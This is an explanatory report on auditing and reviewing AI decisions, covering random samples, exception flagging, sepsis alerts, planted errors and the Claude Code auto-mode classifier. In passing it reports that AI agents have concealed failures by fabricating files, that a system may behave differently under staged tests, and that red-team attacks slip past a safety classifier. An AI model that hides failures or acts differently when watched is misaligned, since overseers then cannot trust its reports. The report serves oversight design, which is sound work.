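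The rule is meant both to find missed abnormalities and to measure how well the laboratory screens, and it calls for a sample that includes both random and higher-risk cases. New York State's version (Wadsworth Center, 2016) applies the 10% to each screener and calls the review "targeted re-examination", but directs laboratories to choose cases at random and include women at higher risk. Laboratories also define high risk differently. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, 2025) reports a survey in which 79% of laboratories counted women with an untreated abnormal smear in the previous year as high-risk, and 67% counted those with a recent abnormal biopsy. Unless a laboratory weights the results, its figures will partly reflect which patients it selected.

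In a CDC example, a laboratory screens 1,000 smears and finds 20 abnormal ones. Rescreening the other 980 turns up 5 more, so the laboratory missed 5 of 25, or 20%, the level above which CDC suggests investigating. But a 10% sample would cover only 98 of the 980 negatives and include, on average, half a missed case. Government inspectors may check as few as 100 smears from a laboratory. Even if all 100 were negatives, inspectors would find no missed cases about 60% of the time at a laboratory with this miss rate.

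The second readers also miss a lot. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites research in which rescreening found only 30% of the missed abnormalities at the mildest threshold and none at higher thresholds. Most US laboratories reported, based on rescreening, that they caught well over 95% of abnormal smears, but large blinded studies found a rate of around 80%. *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) found that manual rescreening reduced the miss rate by less than 1%, and concluded that laboratories can't use it to calculate that rate.

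This makes it hard to identify poor screeners. At a Montreal hospital, Renshaw and colleagues found that individual screeners caught between 64% and 100% of abnormal smears, although some had read only a few hundred, so the extremes may be partly due to chance. Suppose two screeners each read 5,000 smears, of which 150 are abnormal. The good screener catches 90% and misses 15, while the poor one catches 64% and misses 54. If second readers check 10% of the negatives and find 30% of the misses among them, they will find, on average, about 0.5 of the good screener's misses and 1.6 of the poor one's. There is a 20% chance that they find none of the poor screener's misses, and a 36% chance that they find at least one of the good screener's. Reading 5,000 smears takes at least 50 working days under the US limit of 100 a day.

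Gill (2012), a laboratory consultant, argues in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to a US advisory committee, that laboratories have little incentive to rescreen well because poor rescreening makes the original screening look better. If a laboratory's screeners catch 90% of abnormal smears and its second readers find half of the rest, it could calculate that it misses 5%. It could get about the same figure if its screeners catch only 70% and its second readers find one in eight of the rest. Gill also describes a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 smears in three months and found no errors in the work of 33 of its 65 screeners.

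### A quick look at everything

Laboratories can catch more errors with rapid prescreening than with the 10% sample. Someone looks at every smear for about a minute before the full examination, and a pathologist settles any disagreement. *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) compared three methods on 6,135 smears at a community clinic in Brazil. Random review of 10% of the negatives found 7 missed cases, review of higher-risk patients found 32, and rapid prescreening found 132. Prescreening took twice as long as the random review, so it found about nine times as many missed cases per hour. It raised the share of abnormal smears that the laboratory caught from 71% to 92%.

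Prescreening also solves part of the measurement problem. The prescreener looks first, without knowing the result, so the laboratory can see what share of the known abnormal smears the prescreener flagged. It can then divide the number of missed abnormal smears that prescreening found by this share to estimate how many the full examination missed in total. By the late 1990s the UK had adopted a similar approach, with a rapid second look at all negative smears instead of a full rescreen of 10% of them.

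The benefits office should be careful about copying this. Some abnormal cells stand out at once on a slide, but 54 seconds may not be enough to find anything wrong in a claimant's file.

A sample is still the better way to decide whether a large rereading is worthwhile. Turner, Brennan and Dixon (1999), in *Final Report to the NHS Cervical Screening Programme*, estimated that rereading 10,000 smears would cost between £41,000 and £89,000. Finding each additional moderate or severe case would cost over £12,000 if 0.05% of the smears were wrong, but only £332 if 2% were. They warned that small samples give extremely variable estimates. For example, one error in a sample of 200 is compatible with error rates from about 0.01% to 2.7%, a range that includes both of those rates. A Rhode Island hospital reread almost 30,000 smears in 1993 and found that its laboratory had been right in 99.4% of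 cases. A random sample of 1,500 would probably have given a figure within half a percentage point of that.

### Food benefits, and a sample with money attached

SNAP, the US food assistance program, relies on random audits. Each month, every state draws a sample of households that receive benefits, and reviewers recheck whether they qualify and for how much. Federal staff then recheck some of these cases and adjust the state's figure where the two disagree, which helps correct for reviewers' mistakes. The US Department of Agriculture put the national payment error rate for the 2024 fiscal year at 10.93%, counting both overpayments and underpayments. The audits correct very few of these errors directly, but they show which states and which kinds of mistake account for the incorrect payments.

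Under a law that Congress passed in July 2025, states with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. This gives states a strong reason to reduce errors, but also a reason to find fewer of them. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle allegations that they had used a consultant's methods to make their error rates look lower, such as giving extra scrutiny to cases in which reviewers had found errors. The department published no national rate for 2015 or 2016 because it didn't trust the states' data.

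The benefits office should expect the same pressure on a smaller scale if its managers' bonuses depend on the audit. Someone outside the team should draw the sample, and someone should recheck part of it, including cases that passed.

### How samples mislead

**Choosing convenient or suspicious cases.** CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* lists published miss rates for cervical smears ranging from under 1% to 93%, partly because researchers selected the smears differently and partly because they calculated different things. One study found that 0.2% of a random sample of negative smears were abnormal. Another found that 94% were abnormal among 17 negative smears from women later diagnosed with serious abnormalities. The second study helps explain how misses happen, but it doesn't show how common they are. At the benefits office, appealed decisions are a similarly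 selective group.

Missing cases cause the same bias. In a Polish audit, *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, laboratories would not or could not hand over some slides, and the researchers could analyse only 61% of the suspected misses. They compared the missing slides with the rest and found few differences, which is reassuring. An office should make the same comparison when reviewers can't open some of the sampled files.

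**Showing auditors the first verdict.** A second reader who knows that every slide in the pile was first read as negative has reason to expect another negative. Experts who know they are reading suspected misses may instead look for something to find, so the Polish researchers mixed in two randomly chosen slides for each suspect one. Besides having auditors record a judgment before seeing the AI system's decision, the benefits office could mix in files whose correct outcome it already knows.

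**Ignoring clusters.** Errors often share a cause, such as one screener, one employer's payslip format or one software update. If reviewers save time by reading 300 decisions in ten batches of 30, similar cases will repeat the same information. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

n/(1 + (b − 1)ρ)

where b is the batch size and ρ measures how alike the results within a batch are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. With ρ at only 0.1, the 300 reviews are worth about 77 independent ones. Choosing individual decisions from across the day avoids this.

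Reporting an error rate each month protects people only if someone is responsible for acting on it and has agreed what to do. The benefits reviewers normally find about 11 errors in a week's random sample. If the office investigates whenever they find 20 or more, it will have a false alarm about one week in 90, and it will detect a doubling of the error rate within a week nearly three-quarters of the time. The office also has to decide what to do next, such as pausing the system or switching from sampling to full review.

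The CDC notes that inspectors announce their visits to laboratories unless they are investigating a complaint. Staff may work more carefully that day, but they can't change how they read last month's slides, which are still in the archive. An audit of past work is therefore harder to prepare for than an observed session. This is a reason to sample an AI system's real outputs after it has produced them, because a staged test may look different from ordinary work and lead the system to behave differently.

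### Do random audits make people more careful?

Defenders of sampling can argue that, besides finding errors, audits change how people work when nobody is checking, and that unpredictability lets auditors achieve this by reviewing only a small share of the work. If auditors check a random 15% of cases, someone who cuts corners once has a 15% chance of being audited on that case, but someone who does it 20 times has a 96% chance of being audited on at least one of them.

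Henrik Kleven and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, published in 2011 as *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* The tax authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and later sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Both led people to report more of the income that only they could report. Neither had an effect on reporting of income that employers and banks had already disclosed, where there was almost no cheating to deter. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw used more than 53,000 random audits in the UK. Audited people reported more tax for at least five years afterward, but only if the auditors had found an error.

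Audits can also backfire. Sebastian Beer and colleagues studied self-employed US taxpayers and found that those whose audit led to no extra tax reported less income afterward. Some may have concluded that auditors don't find much. Screeners at a laboratory that rescreens badly could conclude the same about rescreening.

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to AI review, because tax cheats stand to gain money, while a tired reviewer mostly gains time. Deterrence also acts on people, so it may influence the reviewers and the company that supplies the AI system, but there is no good reason to assume it will make the system itself more careful.

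An audit of reviewers has to detect carelessness, and a wrong outcome is a poor sign of it. Gill points out that a negative smear stays negative however badly someone screened it, or even if nobody did. Suppose a benefits reviewer approves 60 random decisions a day without reading them, and on average only 0.6 of them are wrong. A colleague who rechecks 15% of the decisions and never misses an error will need about 33 working days to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the colleague instead checks whether the reviewer opened the payslip, the first day's nine cases should be enough to show that the reviewer isn't reading them.

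## What goes wrong when people see only exceptions?

A random sample shows how often an AI system is wrong, but it stops few of the errors. If the benefits office mainly wants to stop them, its reviewers should read the decisions most likely to be wrong. All the other decisions then take effect unread, so the result depends on how the office picks out its exceptions. There are four common methods:

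- **Fixed rules**: every output of a certain kind goes to a person, such as every decision to stop a payment.
- **A confidence score**: an output goes to a person when the system's estimate that it is right falls below a cut-off.
- **A second model**: another AI system reads each output and flags the ones that look wrong.
- **Requests for help**: the AI system itself stops and asks a person.

Fixed rules are easy to inspect, but they cover only the problems somebody foresaw. The other methods can catch unexpected problems if the output looks doubtful in some way.

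Suppose the office has a good risk score, and the 300 riskiest decisions contain 16 of the day's 20 errors rather than the 12 assumed earlier. A random 300 would contain about 3. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors in the files they read, they correct 12 a day, compared with about 2 in a random sample. Errors also make up about 1 in 19 of those files instead of 1 in 100, which should help because people tend to miss things they rarely see.

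### When is a review worth its cost?

C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters, worked out the standard answer in papers published in 1957 and 1970. Under **Chow's rule**, the machine should pass a case to a person when

p × K > c

where p is the chance that the machine is wrong, K is the cost of an error and c is the cost of a review. The escalation threshold is therefore c/K. If a review takes six minutes and the office considers a wrong decision as bad as two hours of lost staff time, the threshold is 6/120, or 5%. If the office also counts the claimant's missed rent and puts the total at ten hours, the threshold falls to 1%.

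The rule in this form assumes that a review fixes every error. If reviewers catch 75% of errors, a review prevents only three-quarters of the expected harm, so the threshold rises from 5% to 6.7%. The rule also assumes that there are enough reviewers. If 500 decisions exceed the threshold and the office can read only 300, managers have to skip 200 reviews that would have been worth their cost, which is a good reason to hire more reviewers.

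**Learning to defer**, a family of methods developed since 2018, also takes into account whether the person would do better than the machine. Suppose the AI system has a 20% chance of being wrong about each of two claims. The first has a blurry payslip, and a reviewer who phones the employer will be wrong only 2% of the time. The second is missing the claimant's accounts, and the reviewer would also be wrong 20% of the time. Chow's rule sends both claims to a person, while learning to defer sends only the first, where six minutes of review prevents about 22 minutes of expected harm (18% of 120 minutes). The drawback is that the office needs records of how its reviewers perform on each kind of case.

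In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) add the condition that the person's answer must be able to change what the organisation does. Suppose an office pays whenever a claimant probably qualifies. The AI system estimates a 95% chance that a claimant qualifies, and a reviewer might revise that to anything between 80% and 99%. The reviewer knows more than the system, but the office pays either way, so the review has no effect. Shah and colleagues prove that the expected value of consulting a person comes entirely from the answers that would change the action.

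They tested the idea with an AI classifier and five radiologists who had read the same 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. They ranked images by how much a radiologist's answer was likely to improve the decision. When missed diseases and false alarms counted equally, reviewing 20 of every 100 images in that order corrected a net 16 errors, compared with 14 when they chose the images closest to the classifier's decision threshold and 8 when they chose at random. When a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, ranking by likely improvement and choosing by closeness to the threshold did almost equally well. When false alarms counted five times as much, review hardly helped. On average, 97% of the cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most would have led to the same action anyway.

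That classifier was wrong far more often than the benefits system, so the office shouldn't expect gains of this size. The simpler method is still encouraging, because it needs no model of the reviewer. An office could start by reading the decisions that a small change in the evidence would alter.

### Half the harm in 5% of the decisions

A hiring audit shows both how well targeted review can work and what its limits are. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) scored each candidate twice, once with their real profile and once with their sex, race and age group changed to those of the favoured group. Candidates counted as harmed if the system rejected their real profile but would have advanced the altered one. Barach then ranked all decisions by how much the score changed.

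The top 5% of decisions contained 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers picked people by group membership or at random. Harmed candidates made up only 0.9% of the 14,653 decisions, so about one in ten of the targeted reviews would have found one. But reviewers would have had to check 34% of the decisions to find 80% of the harmed candidates, and 54% to find 90%, because much of the remaining harm was spread thinly through cases that didn't stand out.

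The decisions came from a scoring system that Barach trained on US census data, not from an employer, and an income above $50,000 stood in for being hired. The same double scoring defined who was harmed, so the audit tested the ranking on harms it was designed to detect. Discrimination that works through education or working hours would not have counted as harm.

### How Claude Code chooses what to block

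Claude Code's auto mode combines three of the four methods. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, fixed rules stop a few actions from running automatically, such as commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting critical folders. The agent also has a tool for asking the user questions. A second model, the classifier, does most of the remaining selection.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process. Reading files, searching code and editing files inside the project need no check. Riskier actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which has more than 20 default rules about what to block. They cover:

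- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- using code, credentials or services that the agent has no reason to trust
- bypassing review or changing other people's work.

The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete copies of the code on a shared server. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a plausible excuse might change its decision.

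A fast filter checks each of these actions first, and a slower step reconsiders only what the filter flags. On its own, the filter would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With the slower step added, wrong blocks fall to 0.4% but misses rise to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

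Few blocked actions need a person's decision. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds a safer way to continue, or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and if nobody is there, it ends the session. People who review only exceptions don't see the actions that the classifier wrongly allows.

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that improvement was on attacks Anthropic had already seen. On a set that Apollo withheld, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The attacks were deliberately difficult,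 so 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode misses danger in ordinary use. The improvement suggests that a flagging system can get better when outsiders look for what it misses.

### Confident errors

In the benefits office, four errors a day fall outside the 300 exceptions, and the AI system may assign high confidence to all of them. If it misreads earnings of 1,450 as 14,500, for example, it can reason correctly from the wrong figure and refuse the claim with a high confidence score.

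A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) point out that an error in shared reference material can mislead both the reviewer and the second model. Requests for help depend on the system reporting its own problems, which it may not do. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files.

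Lowering the threshold is an expensive remedy, since the 1,700 unflagged decisions contain only one error in 425. Tao and Jiang (2026), in *PAIRAUDIT*, instead replace part of the review queue without making it longer. They worked on network security, where detectors can confidently classify a new kind of attack as harmless. Applied to the benefits office, their method would work roughly like this:

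1. Keep 200 of the 300 exceptions.
2. Find 100 unflagged decisions that look odd beside related ones, such as a refusal for one worker when colleagues on similar pay qualified.
3. Pair each of these with one of the other 100 exceptions, and have reviewers read randomly chosen pairs.
4. Swap in the rest of the new cases only if the results make it at least 95% likely that they contain more errors than the exceptions they replace.

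In all four of Tao and Jiang's main tests, this corrected more errors on average than reviewing the least certain cases, including more errors on new kinds of attack. Testing the swap used about 5% of the review budget. At the benefits office, errors are so rare that most pairs would contain none, and it could take days or weeks to learn whether the swap was worthwhile. The method also relies on a guess about what hidden errors look like, which a random audit of unflagged decisions doesn't need.

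### When the flagging gets worse

A score that works in January may not work in June. Employers change their payslips, a software update alters how the system reads them, or a new kind of claim arrives. If flagging recall falls from 80% to 50%, reviewers have fewer errors to find, and the system seems to be improving. If the system also makes more errors, the two changes can cancel out in the reviewers' records:

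| | Errors per day | Errors among the exceptions | Corrected | Not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Flagging recall falls to 50% | 20 | 10 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Recall falls to 50% and errors rise to 32 | 32 | 16 | 12 | 20 |

In the last row, reviewers still correct 12 errors a day, but the number of people left with a wrong decision has risen from 8 to 20.

A fall in the count may also mean that the AI system has improved. To tell the difference, Gan and Gan suggest testing the checker by itself on new cases from current work with known correct answers. Where natural errors are too rare, the office can plant some, but this tests only whether the flagging still works on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

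### Nobody labels the unflagged outputs

Reviewers record whether each of the office's 300 exceptions was right or wrong, but nobody does this for the other 1,700 decisions. The office can tell from this record that reviewers corrected 12 exceptions, but not whether 4 or 40 of the unflagged decisions were wrong. Researchers call this the **selective labels** problem.

Retraining can make the problem worse. If the office trains the next version of the system on its reviewers' corrections, the training data will contain mainly cases that already looked doubtful and few of the confident misreadings. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a related feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour outputs that are easy to approve. They don't show this happening in a deployed system.

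In some fields, organizations can get labels for cases the system did not flag. Customers report many of the frauds a bank missed. A hospital can find most cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in its patients' records, whether or not an alert went off. But the alert can still affect the label. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* warns that alerts may have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and cultures, which the study used to decide who had sepsis.

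People whom the benefits office wrongly refused may appeal, but those it overpaid probably won't, so the office has to read some unflagged decisions to find errors that nobody reports.

### Too many false alarms

Epic, a US company that makes hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* recounts that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, which may have made the model less accurate. But many patients were also very ill, and busy staff can get more alerts than they can handle even when the alerts are accurate.

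An external validation in 2021 found that the model performed much worse than earlier reports had suggested. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so hospital staff got about seven false alarms for every true one.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

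Most of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. At the Michigan site, about 41 in every 1,000 patients in the analysis had it, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also wrongly flagged 17% of the other 959, or about 163 people, so only 13% of the 188 flagged patients had sepsis.

The burden also depends on whether one counts patients or scores. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but counting each score separately gave about 24 false alerts for every true one.

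A low share of correct alerts doesn't by itself make a system bad. Only 5% of the cases flagged as exceptions at the benefits office contain errors, a lower share of correct alerts than the sepsis model's. But the office's reviewers have set aside hours to read exceptions, while a sepsis alert interrupts a nurse who is doing something else. Under Chow's rule, many false alarms can be worth one saved life, as long as staff keep responding to alerts. If they stop, the catch rate falls and the calculation no longer holds.

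Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients and to silence repeat alerts, for example during the eight hours after the first. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

### Thresholds that creep up

An organisation with too many exceptions can shorten the queue by raising the escalation threshold. Suppose the benefits office cuts its exceptions from 300 to 200 a day, and the errors among them fall from 16 to 14. The share of exceptions that are wrong rises from 5.3% to 7%, so the flagging looks more precise. But unflagged errors have also risen, from 4 to 6 a day, and no report shows the increase.

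Raising the threshold may still be the right decision. If staff shortages leave the office with only 20 hours of review a day, reviewers can spend four minutes on each of 300 exceptions. On the curve used earlier, in which every three minutes of reading halves the remaining errors, they would catch about 9.6 of the 16 errors. If a higher threshold cut the exceptions to 200, they could spend six minutes on each and would catch 10.5 of the 14 errors.

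It matters whether someone responsible for the risk has chosen the cut-off for alerts. One hospital made this choice openly. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier alert had produced so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged. The team deliberately chose a cut-off for the next alert that would avoid this, and reported that the new alert caught 76% of cases against a target of 80%.

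Claude Code users have loosened their checks with less scrutiny. In June 2026, the share who had created their own rules for approving shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each rule spares the user some interruptions, but an employer may never learn how many actions no longer need approval. Auto mode now suspends the broadest of these rules while it runs. An office could get similar protection by requiring a named manager to approve each threshold change, along with an estimate of how many more errors will go out.

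### Reviewers who lose skill and context

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process leaves people with its hardest tasks while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled. Similarly, reviewers who see only exceptions get the blurry payslips and the contradictory evidence, but may forget what an ordinary claim looks like. Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

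The most direct evidence comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort may explain part of the fall. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. Those experiments concern skills that people never acquired rather than lost. None of this research covered exception reviewers, who still read difficult files all day and may keep more of their skill.

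Gan and Gan also built a model of an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for, given how good its automated checker is. It covers the whole cost of any errors, so it has no incentive to neglect them. These are simulated results:

| | Errors detected while the checker works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest checker | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Strongest checker | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

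With the strongest checker, routine practice no longer seems worthwhile, so staff are least prepared when the checker fails. This can still be a reasonable trade, because even when the checker is down a fifth of the time, the organisation with the strongest one misses fewer errors overall, 8.8% compared with 15.0%. The argument for extra practice is therefore strongest where errors during a failure would be catastrophic, or where work must continue while the checker is down.

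Some may object that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to keep track of. This suggests that adapting to agents will be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work.

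Some industries require practice. US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status, and airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In the benefits office, each reviewer could decide two ordinary claims a day from scratch. At 15 minutes each, these would take two and a half of the team's 30 hours, enough time for 25 reviews. If the office stopped reviewing its 25 least risky exceptions, it would probably miss less than one additional error a day.

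## How can one tell whether review works?

The figures that are easiest to collect, such as approval rates, are weak evidence of whether review works. Suppose two reviewers at the benefits office are each given 1,000 decisions, 10 of which are wrong, and each rejects 30. The first rejects 8 of the wrong decisions and 22 correct ones. The second rejects 30 at random without opening a file, and will usually catch none of the errors. Both have an approval rate of 97%, the same as that of Claude Code's users.

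A low override rate is just as ambiguous. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That would be a good result if the system was right 95% of the time and officers overrode only its mistakes, but a bad one if it was wrong in 20% of cases.

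Override rates are more useful when they are zero. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing it. A benefits reviewer who reads 1,200 randomly selected decisions in four weeks should come across about 12 errors, so zero overrides would be hard to explain.

Checking whether the overrides were right also helps. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests this as one test for "fictional human oversight", which keeps the appearance of human control but not the substance. A senior colleague who reread the 60 rejected decisions would quickly see the difference between the two reviewers, but wouldn't find the 2 errors that the first reviewer approved.

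Coverage measures how many files people opened, not how many errors they caught. Time per item can rule out effective review but can't prove it. If 40% of reviews are too short for anyone to have found and read the payslip, and errors are as common in those files as in the rest, reviewers can't be catching more than 60% of misread payslips. But a ten-minute review may only mean that the reviewer left the file open while doing something else.

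Reviewers' speed and confidence are also weak evidence that review works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an AI agent's work with a new interface found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to slip known errors into reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. If they catch 60 of 200, the estimated catch rate is 30%. The 95% margin of error is roughly

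1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

where c is the estimated catch rate and n is the number of planted errors. Here it is about six percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 24% and 36%. Halving the margin would take 800 planted errors.

If the benefits office plants six errors a day among its 300 exceptions, it will have planted 200 in about seven weeks. By then each reviewer will have seen only about 40 of them. At a catch rate of 75%, each reviewer's result would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points, which is too wide to separate a good reviewer from an average one. Anthropic's approval study used one planted dangerous command per tester, so it measured the group's catch rate but not any individual's.

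The office also has to make sure that a planted refusal never reaches a claimant, whatever the reviewer decides.

Planted errors could also be used to test reviewers at the leading AI companies, where AI monitors now do most of the checking of agents' research work and pass possible problems to people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) found no comparable public test of these reviewers. It warns that a surge of flagged actions could greatly increase the time reviewers take to review and fix problems, so a useful test would plant some errors on a busy day.

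### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airport security is probably the longest-running user of planted errors. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says that the company, a British defence contractor, has supported the UK's programme for over 20 years. **Threat image projection** works like this:

1. The software selects between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags and adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the picture on the screen.
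2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one.
3. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the planted item. If not, staff inspect the bag itself.

The system records every hit and miss. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores are too low, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

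Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. Planted images therefore seem better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

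Comparing individuals takes a lot of data. Statisticians measure this with **reliability**, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula predicted it well. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, and 200 gives about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. At six planted errors a day across five reviewers, the benefits office would need about eight months to reach 200 per reviewer. It can use the results to judge the team much sooner, but should be slow to discipline individual reviewers over them.

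The scores became less informative as they rose. Once the average score passed 90%, most screeners had similar scores, and in the last six months it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when this happens.

Airports also hope that planted images make screeners better at finding threats. Most screeners will never see a real bomb at work. Planted images let them see threats more often, which may make threats harder to miss, and give them immediate feedback. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but this could be because screeners improved or because they had come to recognise the images. The study also had no comparison group without planted images, so it can't show whether the images helped screeners find real threats.

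The evidence on motivation is less direct. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) cites general workplace research which found that regular feedback makes people more motivated. Motivation may matter in AI review too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The EDPS recommends threat image projection as a model for keeping people who oversee automated decisions engaged.

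### Can reviewers spot the fakes?

One objection is that planted errors look artificial, so reviewers may learn to spot the fakes instead of the threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues tested this by having 83 screeners search 600 images from an airport's system. About one image in six had an alignment flaw, such as a bomb at an odd angle beside a neatly placed laptop and belt. These flaws made the planted items easier to find, but the researchers estimated that without them the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Screeners who relied on the flaws alone would have found about one planted item in six, whereas the airport's screeners found 88%.

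A bigger problem was that many planted items were in simple bags, whereas a real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered one. When the researchers left out the simple bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 points. Similarly, a wrong figure planted in a two-page claim may be much easier to find than the AI system's own mistakes in a 40-page one.

An organisation can check for this by comparing how often reviewers miss the two kinds of error. Ghanem proposes the ratio

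miss rate on the AI system's own errors / miss rate on planted errors

If reviewers miss 25% of the system's own errors but only 10% of planted ones, the ratio of the two miss rates is 2.5, and the planted errors make review look better than it is. The benefits office could narrow the gap between the rates by planting real errors from earlier audits, with the names and dates changed.

Planted errors can also teach reviewers to look for the wrong thing. If every one is a misread payslip, reviewers will get good at checking payslips and may pay less attention to the rest of the file. Using many kinds of error and replacing them regularly helps. Buser and colleagues warn that feedback in airport screening carries a risk too, because a screener may wrongly assume that a bag is safe when the system reports no planted item. They therefore want airports to keep running covert tests, which also cover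 bag searches and pat-downs.

The benefits office could run a similar test of its whole process by inserting wrong drafts before the flagging step. The share that reviewers stop would depend on both flagging and review. This works only if the flagging method treats an inserted draft like one of the system's own.

Finally, reviewing six planted errors a day would take 36 minutes, or 2% of the office's 30 hours of reviewing time, plus the time to reread any real files that staff had altered. That seems like little time to spend on learning the catch rate.

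### What two reviewers both miss

An office can also estimate its catch rate without planting anything, by having two people review the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts. If the first finds a errors, the second finds b, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = a × b/m

Suppose two benefits reviewers each read the same 600 exceptions. Each finds 24 errors, and 18 of these are the same. The first reviewer therefore found 18 of the second's 24 errors, or 75%. If the first reviewer also caught 75% of all the errors, the total is 32, since 24 is 75% of 32. Together the reviewers found 30, which leaves about 2 that neither found.

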